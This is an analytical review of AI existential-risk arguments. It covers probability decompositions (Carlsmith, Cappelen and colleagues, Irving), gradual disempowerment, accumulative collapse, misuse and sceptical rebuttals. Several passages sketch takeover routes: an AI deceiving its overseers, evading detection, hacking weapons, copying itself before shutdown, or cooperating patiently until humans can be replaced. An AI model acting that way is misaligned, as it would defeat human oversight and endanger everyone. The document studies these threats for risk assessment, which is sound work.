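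A simplified example shows how much this can matter for AI. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and each of three bad steps has a 90% chance of happening if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Each step then has a 50% chance on its own, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But the real chance that all three happen is 36.5%, because if the first happens, AI is probably hard to control, which makes the other two more likely. Multiplication still gives the right answer if the second step is given 82% and the third 89%, but few people would think to raise their numbers that far.

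Carlsmith lists this as a possible bias in his method. It seems most likely to affect premise 5, since a world that had reached that point would already have failed to prevent a trillion dollars of damage, despite having strong reasons to try.

Carlsmith also warns that people hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so each extra premise tends to lower the final estimate. A forecaster who never gives any step more than 95% can't get a result higher than 74% with six steps, or 36% with twenty. A catastrophe could also happen even if one premise were false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two.

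His main reply is that short arguments can also mislead, because they can leave out steps that could fail. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* states its whole argument in its title, but the conclusion holds only if the AI ends up with the wrong goals, defeats humanity, and has no wish to spare anyone. Carlsmith's own premise 5 also contains several unstated steps. To take power, an AI might have to escape detection, obtain money and computers, and overcome people who have AI systems of their own. Someone who listed these steps separately might well arrive at a probability below 40%.

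To check whether the number of premises had affected his answer, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with only three. He gave 65% to dangerous AI being feasible, 35% to safe versions being much harder to build, and 20% to the unsafe ones causing an existential catastrophe. These multiply to about 5% again. He also rewrote the argument as a series of ways that things could go well, and got about a 95% chance of avoiding such a catastrophe. He admits that the agreement between these results is only weak reassurance, because he was already used to the six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

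Forecasters may also be unsure of the probabilities themselves. Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that averages are misleading when the uncertainty about each step is very large. For example, if two steps each have either a 10% or a 90% chance, and nobody knows which, the four equally likely products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their average is 25%, but in three cases out of four the risk is 9% or less. Bates's best estimate of the risk from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%, and he thinks it more likely than not that the true risk is below 3%.

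That is a useful way to describe the uncertainty, but the bad case remains possible. Someone betting on the outcome of those two steps should still use a probability of 25%, because they can't know which case they are in before they bet.

So neither objection shows that a particular number is wrong. The multiple stage fallacy concerns how people choose probabilities, and the rule for multiplying them is sound. Splitting up the argument also gives researchers specific claims to check. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to simpler claims, such as that some capable AI systems will develop goals that conflict with human goals. Evidence can bear on a claim like that much more directly than on a general prediction of "doom".

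Carlsmith had two other doubts that rearranging the premises would not remove. The first was that his story felt like "a very specific way things could go", and he thinks visions of the future like that are generally wrong. The second was that the people he discussed it with most were friends and colleagues who were far more worried about AI than most people.

### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start instead with their four ways humanity might survive. The risk is the chance that all four fail, meaning that AI keeps improving, nobody bans it, its goals are dangerous and nobody reliably stops it.

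They compare this to tossing up to four coins, each with its own bias. Humanity tosses them one at a time and survives as soon as one lands heads. If all four land tails, humanity is destroyed. The table shows how the result changes with each coin's chance of landing heads.

| | AI stops improving | Ban | Safe goals | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
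| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Puts most hope in safe goals | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Puts most hope in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist is nine times as confident as the pessimist in each way of surviving, but their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of more than 6,000. Cappelen and his colleagues think the strong optimist's numbers are unreasonable, because all four ways face serious problems.

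The argument doesn't depend on AI becoming superintelligent, because millions of human-level systems in charge of weapons and much of the economy might also be dangerous. A ban would require rival countries and companies to give up something they each want. Accidents could persuade them to, as the Hindenburg disaster helped end airship travel, but no lesson from an accident has yet shaped a technology for a thousand years.

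An AI with safe goals wouldn't have to love humanity, only to lack any reason to destroy it. It might, for example, leave for space to study mathematics. But the company that built it would then have nothing to sell, so it would build another AI that stayed and worked. Cappelen and colleagues expect AI workers to take on the goals of companies already in conflict with each other, and to compete with humans for resources and control.

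Oversight has to keep working for as long as dangerous AI exists. If the chance of a fatal failure were 0.1% a year, the risk would be about 1% over ten years and 63% over a thousand. Cappelen and colleagues also expect developers to respond to good safety tools by building more powerful systems, until the tools are no longer good enough.

These long periods affect the final number. Carlsmith's estimate of 5.1% covers only the years up to 2070, so its closeness to the moderate optimist's 6.25% is a coincidence.

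Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least 5%. Even someone who gives an 80% chance that AI will stall or be banned must accept a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI will arrive. To keep the total risk below 5%, that person must also believe there is more than a 75% chance that safe goals or oversight will then save humanity. They call this quite a strong attitude, but two independent safeguards that each have a 50% chance of working already give a 75% chance that at least one works. The 80% seems harder to defend, because it requires great confidence that AI will stall or stay banned for thousands of years.

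Starting from the ways humanity could survive doesn't avoid the multiple stage fallacy, because the risk is still calculated by multiplying probabilities. Adding a fifth way to survive, with a 50% chance of success, halves the estimated risk.

### Are the four independent?

The four don't have to be independent for the multiplication to work, as long as each number assumes the earlier ones have failed. Such numbers are again hard to choose well. For instance, an AI with dangerous goals may also try to deceive its overseers, so oversight is less likely to work than it seemed beforehand. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that their challenges to safe goals and to oversight overlap, since an AI in conflict with humanity is harder to control.

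A shared cause can greatly increase the risk that every way of surviving fails. Suppose again that there is an even chance of living in a bad world, where each of the four ways has a 90% chance of failing, or a good one, where each has a 10% chance of failing. Someone who assessed the four separately would give each a 50% chance of failing and calculate a 6.25% risk that they all fail. The actual risk would be about 33%. A reckless race between companies might be such a cause.

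In *What are the odds?*, a commentary on the paper, Grossi (2025) argues that the relationships between the layers make destruction more likely than it first appears to someone with no view about them. He also distinguishes risk from uncertainty. A gambler playing roulette faces risk, because the odds are known, but nobody has comparable odds for AI.

The success of one safeguard can also cause another to fail. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody feels the need to ban further research, and by 2040 developers have built an AI that gets past the safety system and kills everyone. They think safety researchers should plan how to turn an accident, or a near miss, into support for a ban, but they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen.

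### Irving's 50%

Geoffrey Irving has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, at DeepMind and as chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In his TIME essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. That is about ten times Carlsmith's original estimate, and it is a stronger claim because it concerns death, not just the loss of power.

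Irving says that humanity's survival depends on what AI can do, what it is motivated to do, and how people act. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of his essay, lists four AI skills that he thinks would be enough to kill everyone: hacking, persuading people, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other AI systems. He points out that companies deliberately train AI in very similar skills.

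Carlsmith's six premises would have to average about 89% to give a combined probability of 50%. Irving uses the coin flip to express that experts still disagree about several of the most basic questions, and he doesn't claim that kind of precision. A person who gave equal weight to MIRI's 90% and a sceptic's 1% would end up at about 45% without having a firm opinion on any single step, so that number would reflect the state of the debate at least as much as the risk from AI.

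Irving believes these disagreements probably won't be settled until it is too late to change course, and that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. He therefore wants to pause AI development now. Kokotajlo and Erdil did not reach the same conclusion about a pause, but they agreed that the gap between their own estimates, 20% and more than 50%, wasn't huge and that the world needed a serious plan in either case.

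## Routes to extinction through slow loss of control or human misuse

People might hand over control to AI a little at a time, for reasons that make sense each time, or they might use an obedient AI to do the damage themselves. Neither route requires an AI with the wrong goals to take power from people who want to keep it, which is the scenario in most of the arguments so far.

### How people could lose control gradually

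*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the slow route to extinction. One of its examples is a cup of coffee, which farmers, logistics workers and baristas supply because they want to be paid. The customer can pay them because someone pays for the customer's work too. American consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to pay workers. Because the economy is mostly people making things for other people, it serves them fairly well even when nobody in charge cares about them.

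Kulveit and colleagues think people keep economies, states and cultures serving human interests in two ways. They do it openly when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also do it without trying, because these systems need human work and thought and will eventually collapse if they don't meet people's basic needs. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, these systems will no longer need people. People will then lose much of their open influence too, since a strike achieves little when the employer doesn't need the strikers.

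A government that taxes people's wages has a reason to educate them and let them prosper. Its police and soldiers come from the same population, so if it treats people too badly, it risks a coup or a refusal to obey orders. In one scenario, AI takes over most jobs, and taxes on AI companies replace taxes on wages. Neighbouring countries automate their armies, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that a country that fails to adopt the better system may then look irresponsible. The government automates its army too, and the new army never refuses an order. Elections continue, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them, and the police use AI surveillance to stop protests before they grow. The government then loses very little by ignoring its citizens, even though nobody planned this and every AI did what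 its operators asked.

A dictator could also cause this on purpose. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that dictators now need supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, and that loyal AI could do those jobs instead.

The best real-world evidence comes from rentier states, whose governments live mainly on income such as oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues observe that people who pay no tax take less part in politics, and that the government can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, goes further, claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty". This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money has paid for schools, hospitals and many government jobs. The Gulf states therefore support only half of the argument, since they show that a government that doesn't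 need its citizens' taxes can deny them political power but may still keep them comfortable. Even these governments need people as soldiers and officials, so their example doesn't show what would happen if that need disappeared.

Taxing AI companies and sharing out the money might not protect people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would then depend on the state just as the state stopped depending on them. The companies could also spend their wealth on changing laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Culture might not protect people either. In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading one without any human followers.

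Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that handing decisions to AI could be good. He argues that humans are often selfish and incompetent, and that well-aligned AI might give them more effective control over their situation, as a good lawyer does for a client. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, points out that the aristocracy lost influence in the industrial revolution and that people don't generally consider this bad.

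Both are right that losing relative power isn't necessarily a catastrophe. But the aristocrats lost power to other people. Davidson's argument also depends on whom the AI serves, because an AI that faithfully serves a ministry will help citizens only as far as the ministry wants it to.

### Would anyone die?

In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people may be richer than they are today but control an ever smaller share of the economy. In the more extreme one, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities. They argue only briefly that extinction is plausible, on the grounds that the loss of power would be global and permanent and that human flourishing takes substantial resources.

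Other authors fill in some of the gap. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart in which AI spreads and people lose their jobs and can no longer pay for what they need to survive. Critch and Tsimerman describe a scenario in which farmland becomes more profitable as a site for solar panels. Food runs short, and pollution that doesn't harm machines gets worse. Protests fail because robots have legal rights by then and outnumber human voters. Most of the remaining people die within a few years after the world gives up farming.

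This scenario ends in extinction only if nobody with enough power sets aside some farmland for humans, which is a lot to assume. If a few people still own the AI companies, they will keep enough farmland to feed themselves. Billions of others might starve, which would be an appalling crime but not extinction. If AI systems are in charge, even slight concern for people might be enough for them to spare some farmland, as Christiano's reply to Soares suggests. Extinction therefore requires the owners to lose control, and either the AI systems to be completely indifferent to people or competition to be so fierce that anyone who spares the farmland soon loses it.

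Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 estimate by Andrew Critch, who gave a 50% chance, on top of other dangers, that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction. He thought the handover would most likely come between 2030 and 2040, and that the last survivors would die between 2040 and 2050, after AI had automated enough industries to run an economy without humans. Krueger (2026), a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, wrote that complete disempowerment and extinction "could be more likely than not", but that estimate includes sudden takeovers, so it isn't an estimate of the slow route alone.

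### Many small failures and one trigger

In the gradual story, economies and governments may work very well but no longer serve people. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) describes a different slow route, in which economies and governments break down. She calls the usual picture "decisive" because it has a single abrupt cause, such as a superintelligence that takes over. In her "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller harms from many AI systems build up and weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

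Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, criminals can break into household devices, and governments watch nearly everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society survives all this until an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. A healthier society might have recovered, but years of disinformation have left people too distrustful to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

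The hypothesis relies on critical thresholds, beyond which a small disturbance can set off a large, self-reinforcing change. Electrical grids can fail this way when one station goes down and others can't cope with the extra load. Kasirzadeh leaves it to later research to work out where a society's thresholds lie. Until someone does, it will be hard to tell a society that is close to collapse from one that merely has many problems.

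Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, citing how a local outbreak of Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This explains how a collapse could spread globally, but not why the survivors would never rebuild, or why people who grow their own food and have never relied on a power grid would die. Her definition of an existential catastrophe requires only that the collapse be permanent. Extinction would require something else to reach and kill the survivors, and whether anything could depends mostly on physical limits.

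Kasirzadeh's hypothesis may be more useful for deciding what to work on. Hinton has said that his worries about AI differ from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, whose concerns he did not consider "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right, surveillance, disinformation and job losses also matter for humanity's survival, because they affect how well society would withstand the next shock.

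### Would people notice and resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both slow scenarios treat people as onlookers. He says they include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. When a technology threatens people's livelihoods, they often organise against it. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks workers displaced by AI may organise better than the Luddites did, since many are highly skilled.

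He also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because countries have such different institutions. The European Union protects workers more than the United States does, for example, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls the economy. Even the expectation of superhuman AI could provoke a reaction strong enough to change or stop its development. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity". *How to Count AIs* (2026) objects more simply that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

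Kulveit and colleagues expected this objection. They argue that people could notice the problem and still fail to stop it, because any company or country that held back would lose ground to those that didn't. People might also keep the vote after it had stopped mattering. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide how to spend it. But that example also helps Jedlička, because English kings lost much of their power openly, through a civil war, an execution and a revolution.

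Jedlička is a little unfair to *Gradual Disempowerment*, which discusses regulation and redistribution at length and explains how they might backfire. He is right that it says little about open conflict, and a decline that nobody resists does seem unlikely. But resistance can fail. The Luddites' direct effect was short-lived, and Jedlička grants that governments may suppress revolts and that some paths could still end in disempowerment. He also warns against assuming that societies will correct themselves this time because they usually have before.

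If Kulveit and colleagues are right about where human influence comes from, resistance will work best while employers still need workers and governments still need soldiers. But people may not feel much urgency then. In the paper's simple model, wages rise at first as AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before AI can do all of them.

Institutions could also adapt too slowly. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy all developed ways to manage their dangers, but point out that institutions can improve and still fall behind. An organisation might keep the authority to switch off an AI but no longer have any acceptable way to run essential services without it.

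### Misuse, war and competition

People could cause a catastrophe themselves by fighting over AI or using it to fight. In deliberate misuse, AI makes someone who wants to do harm more capable. Training an AI to follow instructions doesn't help, because the instructions are harmful. To measure how much AI adds, Sienicki and Sienicki say researchers should compare people who have AI assistance with similar people who have only ordinary tools. They also warn that a good answer to a scientific question doesn't prove that anyone could carry out the work in a laboratory.

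War could escalate without anyone wanting a global disaster. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, countries put AI in charge of huge drone fleets and program them to strike back automatically when an enemy violates a set limit. Leaders tighten these limits to look tough. One violation then sets off a counterattack, which violates another limit, and leaders who try to stop the fighting look weak.

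Competition makes these dangers worse by discouraging caution. A company may want another three months to test its AI but release it anyway because it expects a rival to release first if it waits. The rival may be thinking the same thing. Each acts reasonably given what it expects, but together they make everyone less safe. Sienicki and Sienicki note that legal liability, agreements and customers who want reliable products can all reward care, so this outcome isn't inevitable.

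Human-driven routes also seem more likely to end in disaster than in extinction, unless they put a misaligned AI in a position to kill the survivors. States and companies generally want to win, rule or make money, and they need living people for at least some of that. A murderer who wanted everyone dead would still have to reach every survivor. Most of Critch and Tsimerman's stories leave some people alive. Their drone war kills "almost all humans", a war between companies and governments kills most, and a terrorist attack kills "most or all". Only the story in which AI systems turn on the survivors clearly leaves nobody alive.

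That is one reason to consider the routes together. Sienicki and Sienicki add up existential risk like this:

Total risk = (chance of a catastrophe × chance that it causes a permanent loss) + chance of a permanent loss without a catastrophe

Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, a one-in-five chance that such a catastrophe would cause a permanent loss, and a 3% chance that people permanently lose control without such a catastrophe. The total chance of an existential catastrophe is then 2% plus 3%, or 5%. Someone who considered only sudden disasters would miss the 3%, which is more than half of the total. The 5% covers every kind of existential catastrophe, so it can't be used to tell how likely extinction is.

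The numbers in the formula also affect one another. Competition can lead companies to give AI more access with less testing, which makes both accidents and misuse more likely. If hospitals, banks and power companies all rely on the same AI model, one flaw could make them fail together. Even if they use different models, a power cut can disrupt communications and slow repairs to everything else. If people have already let AI run their armies, electricity and food supply, they will have fewer ways to survive a war or stop a misaligned AI. Gradual disempowerment could therefore make extinction more likely even if it would never kill everyone alone.

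## The case against expecting extinction, and the replies

Many sceptics expect AI to become far more capable but don't expect it to kill everyone. The fullest statement of that view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They class AI with electricity and the internet as a "normal" technology, by which they mean that it will change the world over decades and that people and institutions can stay in charge of it.

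### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor separate capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. A brilliant chemist locked in an empty room has plenty of capability but hardly any power. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sufficiently capable AI to acquire power whatever anyone does, so they think the outcome depends on its goals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they think people can stop that growth from turning into dangerous power. The methods they propose are mostly familiar from engineering, such as audits, circuit breakers, and giving each system access only to what it needs for its task.

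Narayanan and Kapoor also think the word "superintelligence" leads people to make the wrong comparison. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better tools and more knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another tool, so a rogue AI would face people who had AI of their own. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right about persuasion, Vinge's imprisoned machine would have a harder time convincing people to release it.

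*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, mocks the objection to the word. It argues that, by the same reasoning, no machine could be larger than a human, because "large" might refer to height, weight or volume. It adds that Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, even though nobody can say whether he was smarter than Einstein.

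That is a good defence of the word, but it doesn't show that an AI would outmatch people who use AI. Those people can contribute only while they understand what the AI is doing. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that in chess, a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. They think few important tasks are like chess, and much of the disagreement is about whether science and strategy are like it.

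Their best-known argument is that AI's effects will arrive slowly, because a new method has little effect until somebody builds a product with it and organisations learn to use it. Electricity barely showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. People adopt a technology even more slowly when mistakes could kill people, often with good reason. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests, then missed two thirds of cases in practice. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

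A dangerous AI would have to get past the same caution. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anybody put it in charge of something important. MIRI would reply that a clever AI with bad goals would pay for the paperclips and wait. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to help catch it.

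The AI Futures Project objects that the boldest users, rather than the most careful, set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and notes that this happened largely without their institutions' involvement. In the group's own scenario, the users who matter most are the AI companies, the government and the military. An AI company can use its own model for research without first rebuilding a factory.

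The most damaging reply is that a disaster could begin inside a single company, using a model that nobody else had adopted. This leaves the argument about jobs and economic growth intact but makes it much less relevant to extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis because they say it needs a separate study.

### Can society build its defences in time?

The writer Derek Thompson called *AI as Normal Technology* one of the best pieces of writing about AI, then asked what would happen if it was wrong. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan answered that their optimism about misuse depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and was never based on slow adoption. They agree that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. Presumably a misaligned AI wouldn't have to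 either.

History gives Kapoor and Narayanan's position some support. Programs that find software flaws have outperformed humans for years, and anyone can download them, including criminals, but defenders got more out of them because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan think society should prepare for AI in the same way, by testing hospitals and power grids for weaknesses and screening orders for synthetic biology. An AI model can't prevent misuse alone, because it can't determine whether a persuasive email it writes is for marketing or fraud.

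They prefer these defences to limits on who may build or release powerful AI. Rivals can match the leading models within months, so a government would need ever harsher controls to keep the technology scarce. Such controls would also leave the world dependent on a few companies, whose models might all share the same flaw.

Competition doesn't always reward recklessness, either. Among companies developing self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo has done well, while Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that competition did reward recklessness in social media, partly because it is much harder to trace a harm to a feed than to a car.

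They also admit that governments have invested too little in defences and that the transition won't be smooth by default. So "society adapts" is partly a prediction and partly advice that governments haven't yet taken. Adaptation is better suited to dangers that start small, where people can learn from the first attacks and repair the damage, than to an AI that hides its intentions until it can win.

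Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements later resolved the question. But a 2% chance was a good reason to keep measuring, and the comparison leaves out that competition between companies is bringing advanced AI closer.

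The essay says it describes the median outcome and doesn't assign probabilities to others. Someone could therefore agree with all its main predictions and still think there was a one-in-ten chance of disaster. It makes a good case against expecting extinction, but a weaker one against worrying about it.

### Predictions that progress would stall

Some sceptical arguments depended on AI progress stalling. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) reported that efforts to improve AI by training ever larger models had "hit a wall". It found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician, and concluded there was still plenty of time to solve alignment.

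AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. In November 2026 AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, the problem Sable can solve in Yudkowsky and Soares's story. Brookings also cited a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. They may still be right, since companies have also changed their methods and not only scaled them up, but the survey is no longer much reason to think general intelligence is far off.

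Without its failed prediction that there would be plenty of time, the Brookings article reads more like a warning, because it agreed with the pessimists about much else. It described alignment as a major unsolved problem and said that developing generally intelligent systems before making progress on it would be "extremely risky".

The computer scientist Cal Newport makes a similar prediction in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, which he wrote in September 2026, the day after several Anthropic employees said publicly that AI could kill billions of people within a few years. He argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, that it may be impossible, and that making language models bigger "won't be nearly enough". He may be right, since nobody has built one, but similar forecasts have turned out to be wrong, so it would be unwise to rely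 on this one alone.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published in September 2025, restates their thesis as a "long causal chain" between better AI and its effects on society. That chain could remain long even if AI improved quickly. But in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) said that their framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that rapidly improves itself.

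The AI Futures Project expects that kind of self-improvement within two to ten years. It adds that the process could be dangerously fast even without a sudden jump.

The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that claims about imminent superintelligence combine a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast and how far it will go. Sceptics can therefore take a more defensible position than Newport's by accepting that AI will do more and more of its own research, but doubting that this will soon produce something nobody can control.

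### Would people see it coming?

Even a very clever AI needs electricity and chips. In a 2023 article for the magazine Noema, AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues argue that AI depends on humans to mine its metals, build its data centres and lay its cables. In their view, a superintelligence would understand this and try to keep people alive, for the same reason that people should protect the plants that produce their oxygen. It could manage without humans only if the economy were fully automated, which would take a long time, and people could reconsider at each major step.

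Richards and colleagues also reject the idea that smarter species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. The spread of plants helped cause a mass extinction in the Late Devonian, and many of the species that died out were probably more intelligent than plants. Species drive others extinct by competing for resources, hunting them or changing their environment, and the researchers argue that AI can't currently drive humans extinct in any of these ways by itself.

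In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Torben Swoboda and colleagues set out this "checkpoints" argument in premises, which amount to the following:

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after the world had passed several checkpoints. People would have to build it, give up control of its resources, automate the economy, let it have weapons of mass destruction, and lose the ability to shut it down.
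2. At any checkpoint they reach, people have an opportunity to intervene.
3. Therefore people can prevent a superintelligence from destroying humanity.

Critics dispute both premises. Swoboda and colleagues argue that a superintelligence wouldn't need anyone to give it weapons, because it might hack into the systems that control them. It could also earn money on financial markets and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. They think it is more promising to stop before anyone builds a superintelligence, but people would have to recognise the danger in advance and agree not to go further. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined.

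An AI's dependence on human workers is a good reason to doubt that it would attack while it still needed them. But it would need them only until robots could do their jobs, so a patient AI could cooperate until then. Richards and colleagues expected robotics to keep lagging far behind software, but that is another forecast about progress. The checkpoints might also be hard to recognise, because if AI takes over the economy in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe, each step will look like a company saving money.

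The psychologist Steven Pinker once gave a short version of the checkpoint argument. His advice about a malevolent, all-powerful "Doomsday Computer" was "don't build one", and he returned to the difference between AI safety and AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). Yudkowsky and Soares also advise against building one. They agree that people can prevent extinction, which is why they ask for a treaty, but they doubt that people will do it without one.

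### Distraction and human frailty

Richards and colleagues also worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from surveillance, disinformation and other present dangers. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this distraction argument roughly as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate the debate, and turns the attention of companies and politicians to future systems.
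2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the harm that AI does today.
3. Therefore talk of existential risk distracts people from present harm.

Critics mostly attack the first premise. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold after 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than warnings of extinction. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right. The second premise assumes that attention to one danger reduces attention to another, but survey experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found no such trade-off among readers.

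Even if the argument were sound, it wouldn't make extinction less likely, because it is about what people should talk about and spend money on, not whether either of the two premises of the extinction claim is true.

A better version focuses on laws, because a law that addresses one problem can worsen the other, even when people have enough attention for both. A ban on releasing models openly might keep a dangerous one from spreading, but it could also protect monopolies and make it harder for outsiders to examine AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor favour wide access to AI because it strengthens society's defences, but they admit that this could help unleash a superintelligence if their view of AI is wrong.

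The argument from human frailty tries to show that work on superintelligence is mostly unnecessary. Its main premises are:

1. AI can threaten humanity's existence only because people are careless, ignorant, selfish or limited in other ways.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing those weaknesses.
3. There are good reasons to reduce them anyway.
4. If all this is true, there is little need to spend much on scenarios about superintelligence or AI takeover.

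The fourth premise is the weakest, because nobody can find out which human weaknesses matter most without studying the disasters they might lead to. For example, a company deciding how much of its research to hand over to AI can't tell whether it is being careless unless it knows what could go wrong.

Swoboda and colleagues also question the first premise. Several groups of researchers might each act sensibly but produce results that are dangerous in combination. A defender of the argument could call this failure to cooperate a human weakness, but then almost every accident with any technology would result from human weakness, and the premise would tell us very little. It might also be impossible to fix human weaknesses well enough. Hinton and LeCun disagree so widely about AI that at least one of them must be badly wrong, which is a reason to doubt humanity's judgement.

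### Accepting the risk

Some people who think AI could cause human extinction still don't want to stop developing it. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, led a team that looked for ways AI might kill everyone and found that it would be very hard, though not impossible. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), he argues that shutting AI down makes sense only if people don't care much about its benefits, and they care a great deal. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases, improve pandemic surveillance and invest in AI safety research, which would save lives even if no AI ever tried to kill anyone.

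Those are sensible precautions, but Vermeer's argument against a shutdown is hasty. People value flying too, yet they would ground an airliner with a 5% chance of crashing. Many campaigners want to halt only superintelligence, so people could keep the chatbots and medical tools they already have. The question is whether the *additional* benefits of superintelligence are worth the risk.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tries to answer that question for people alive today. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease than like Russian roulette, the comparison critics have made. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure nearly all the diseases that kill them. It might also help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons.

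In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect another 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that it kills everyone immediately. Launching it now then gives people a longer life on average than never launching it if:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years, so that people had 60 years left, the limit would fall to 33%.

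The 97% figure comes from comparing an immediate launch with no launch ever. Bostrom also considers waiting while researchers make AI safer. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts the best delay at 9.4 years. If it starts at 20%, the best delay is about eight months.

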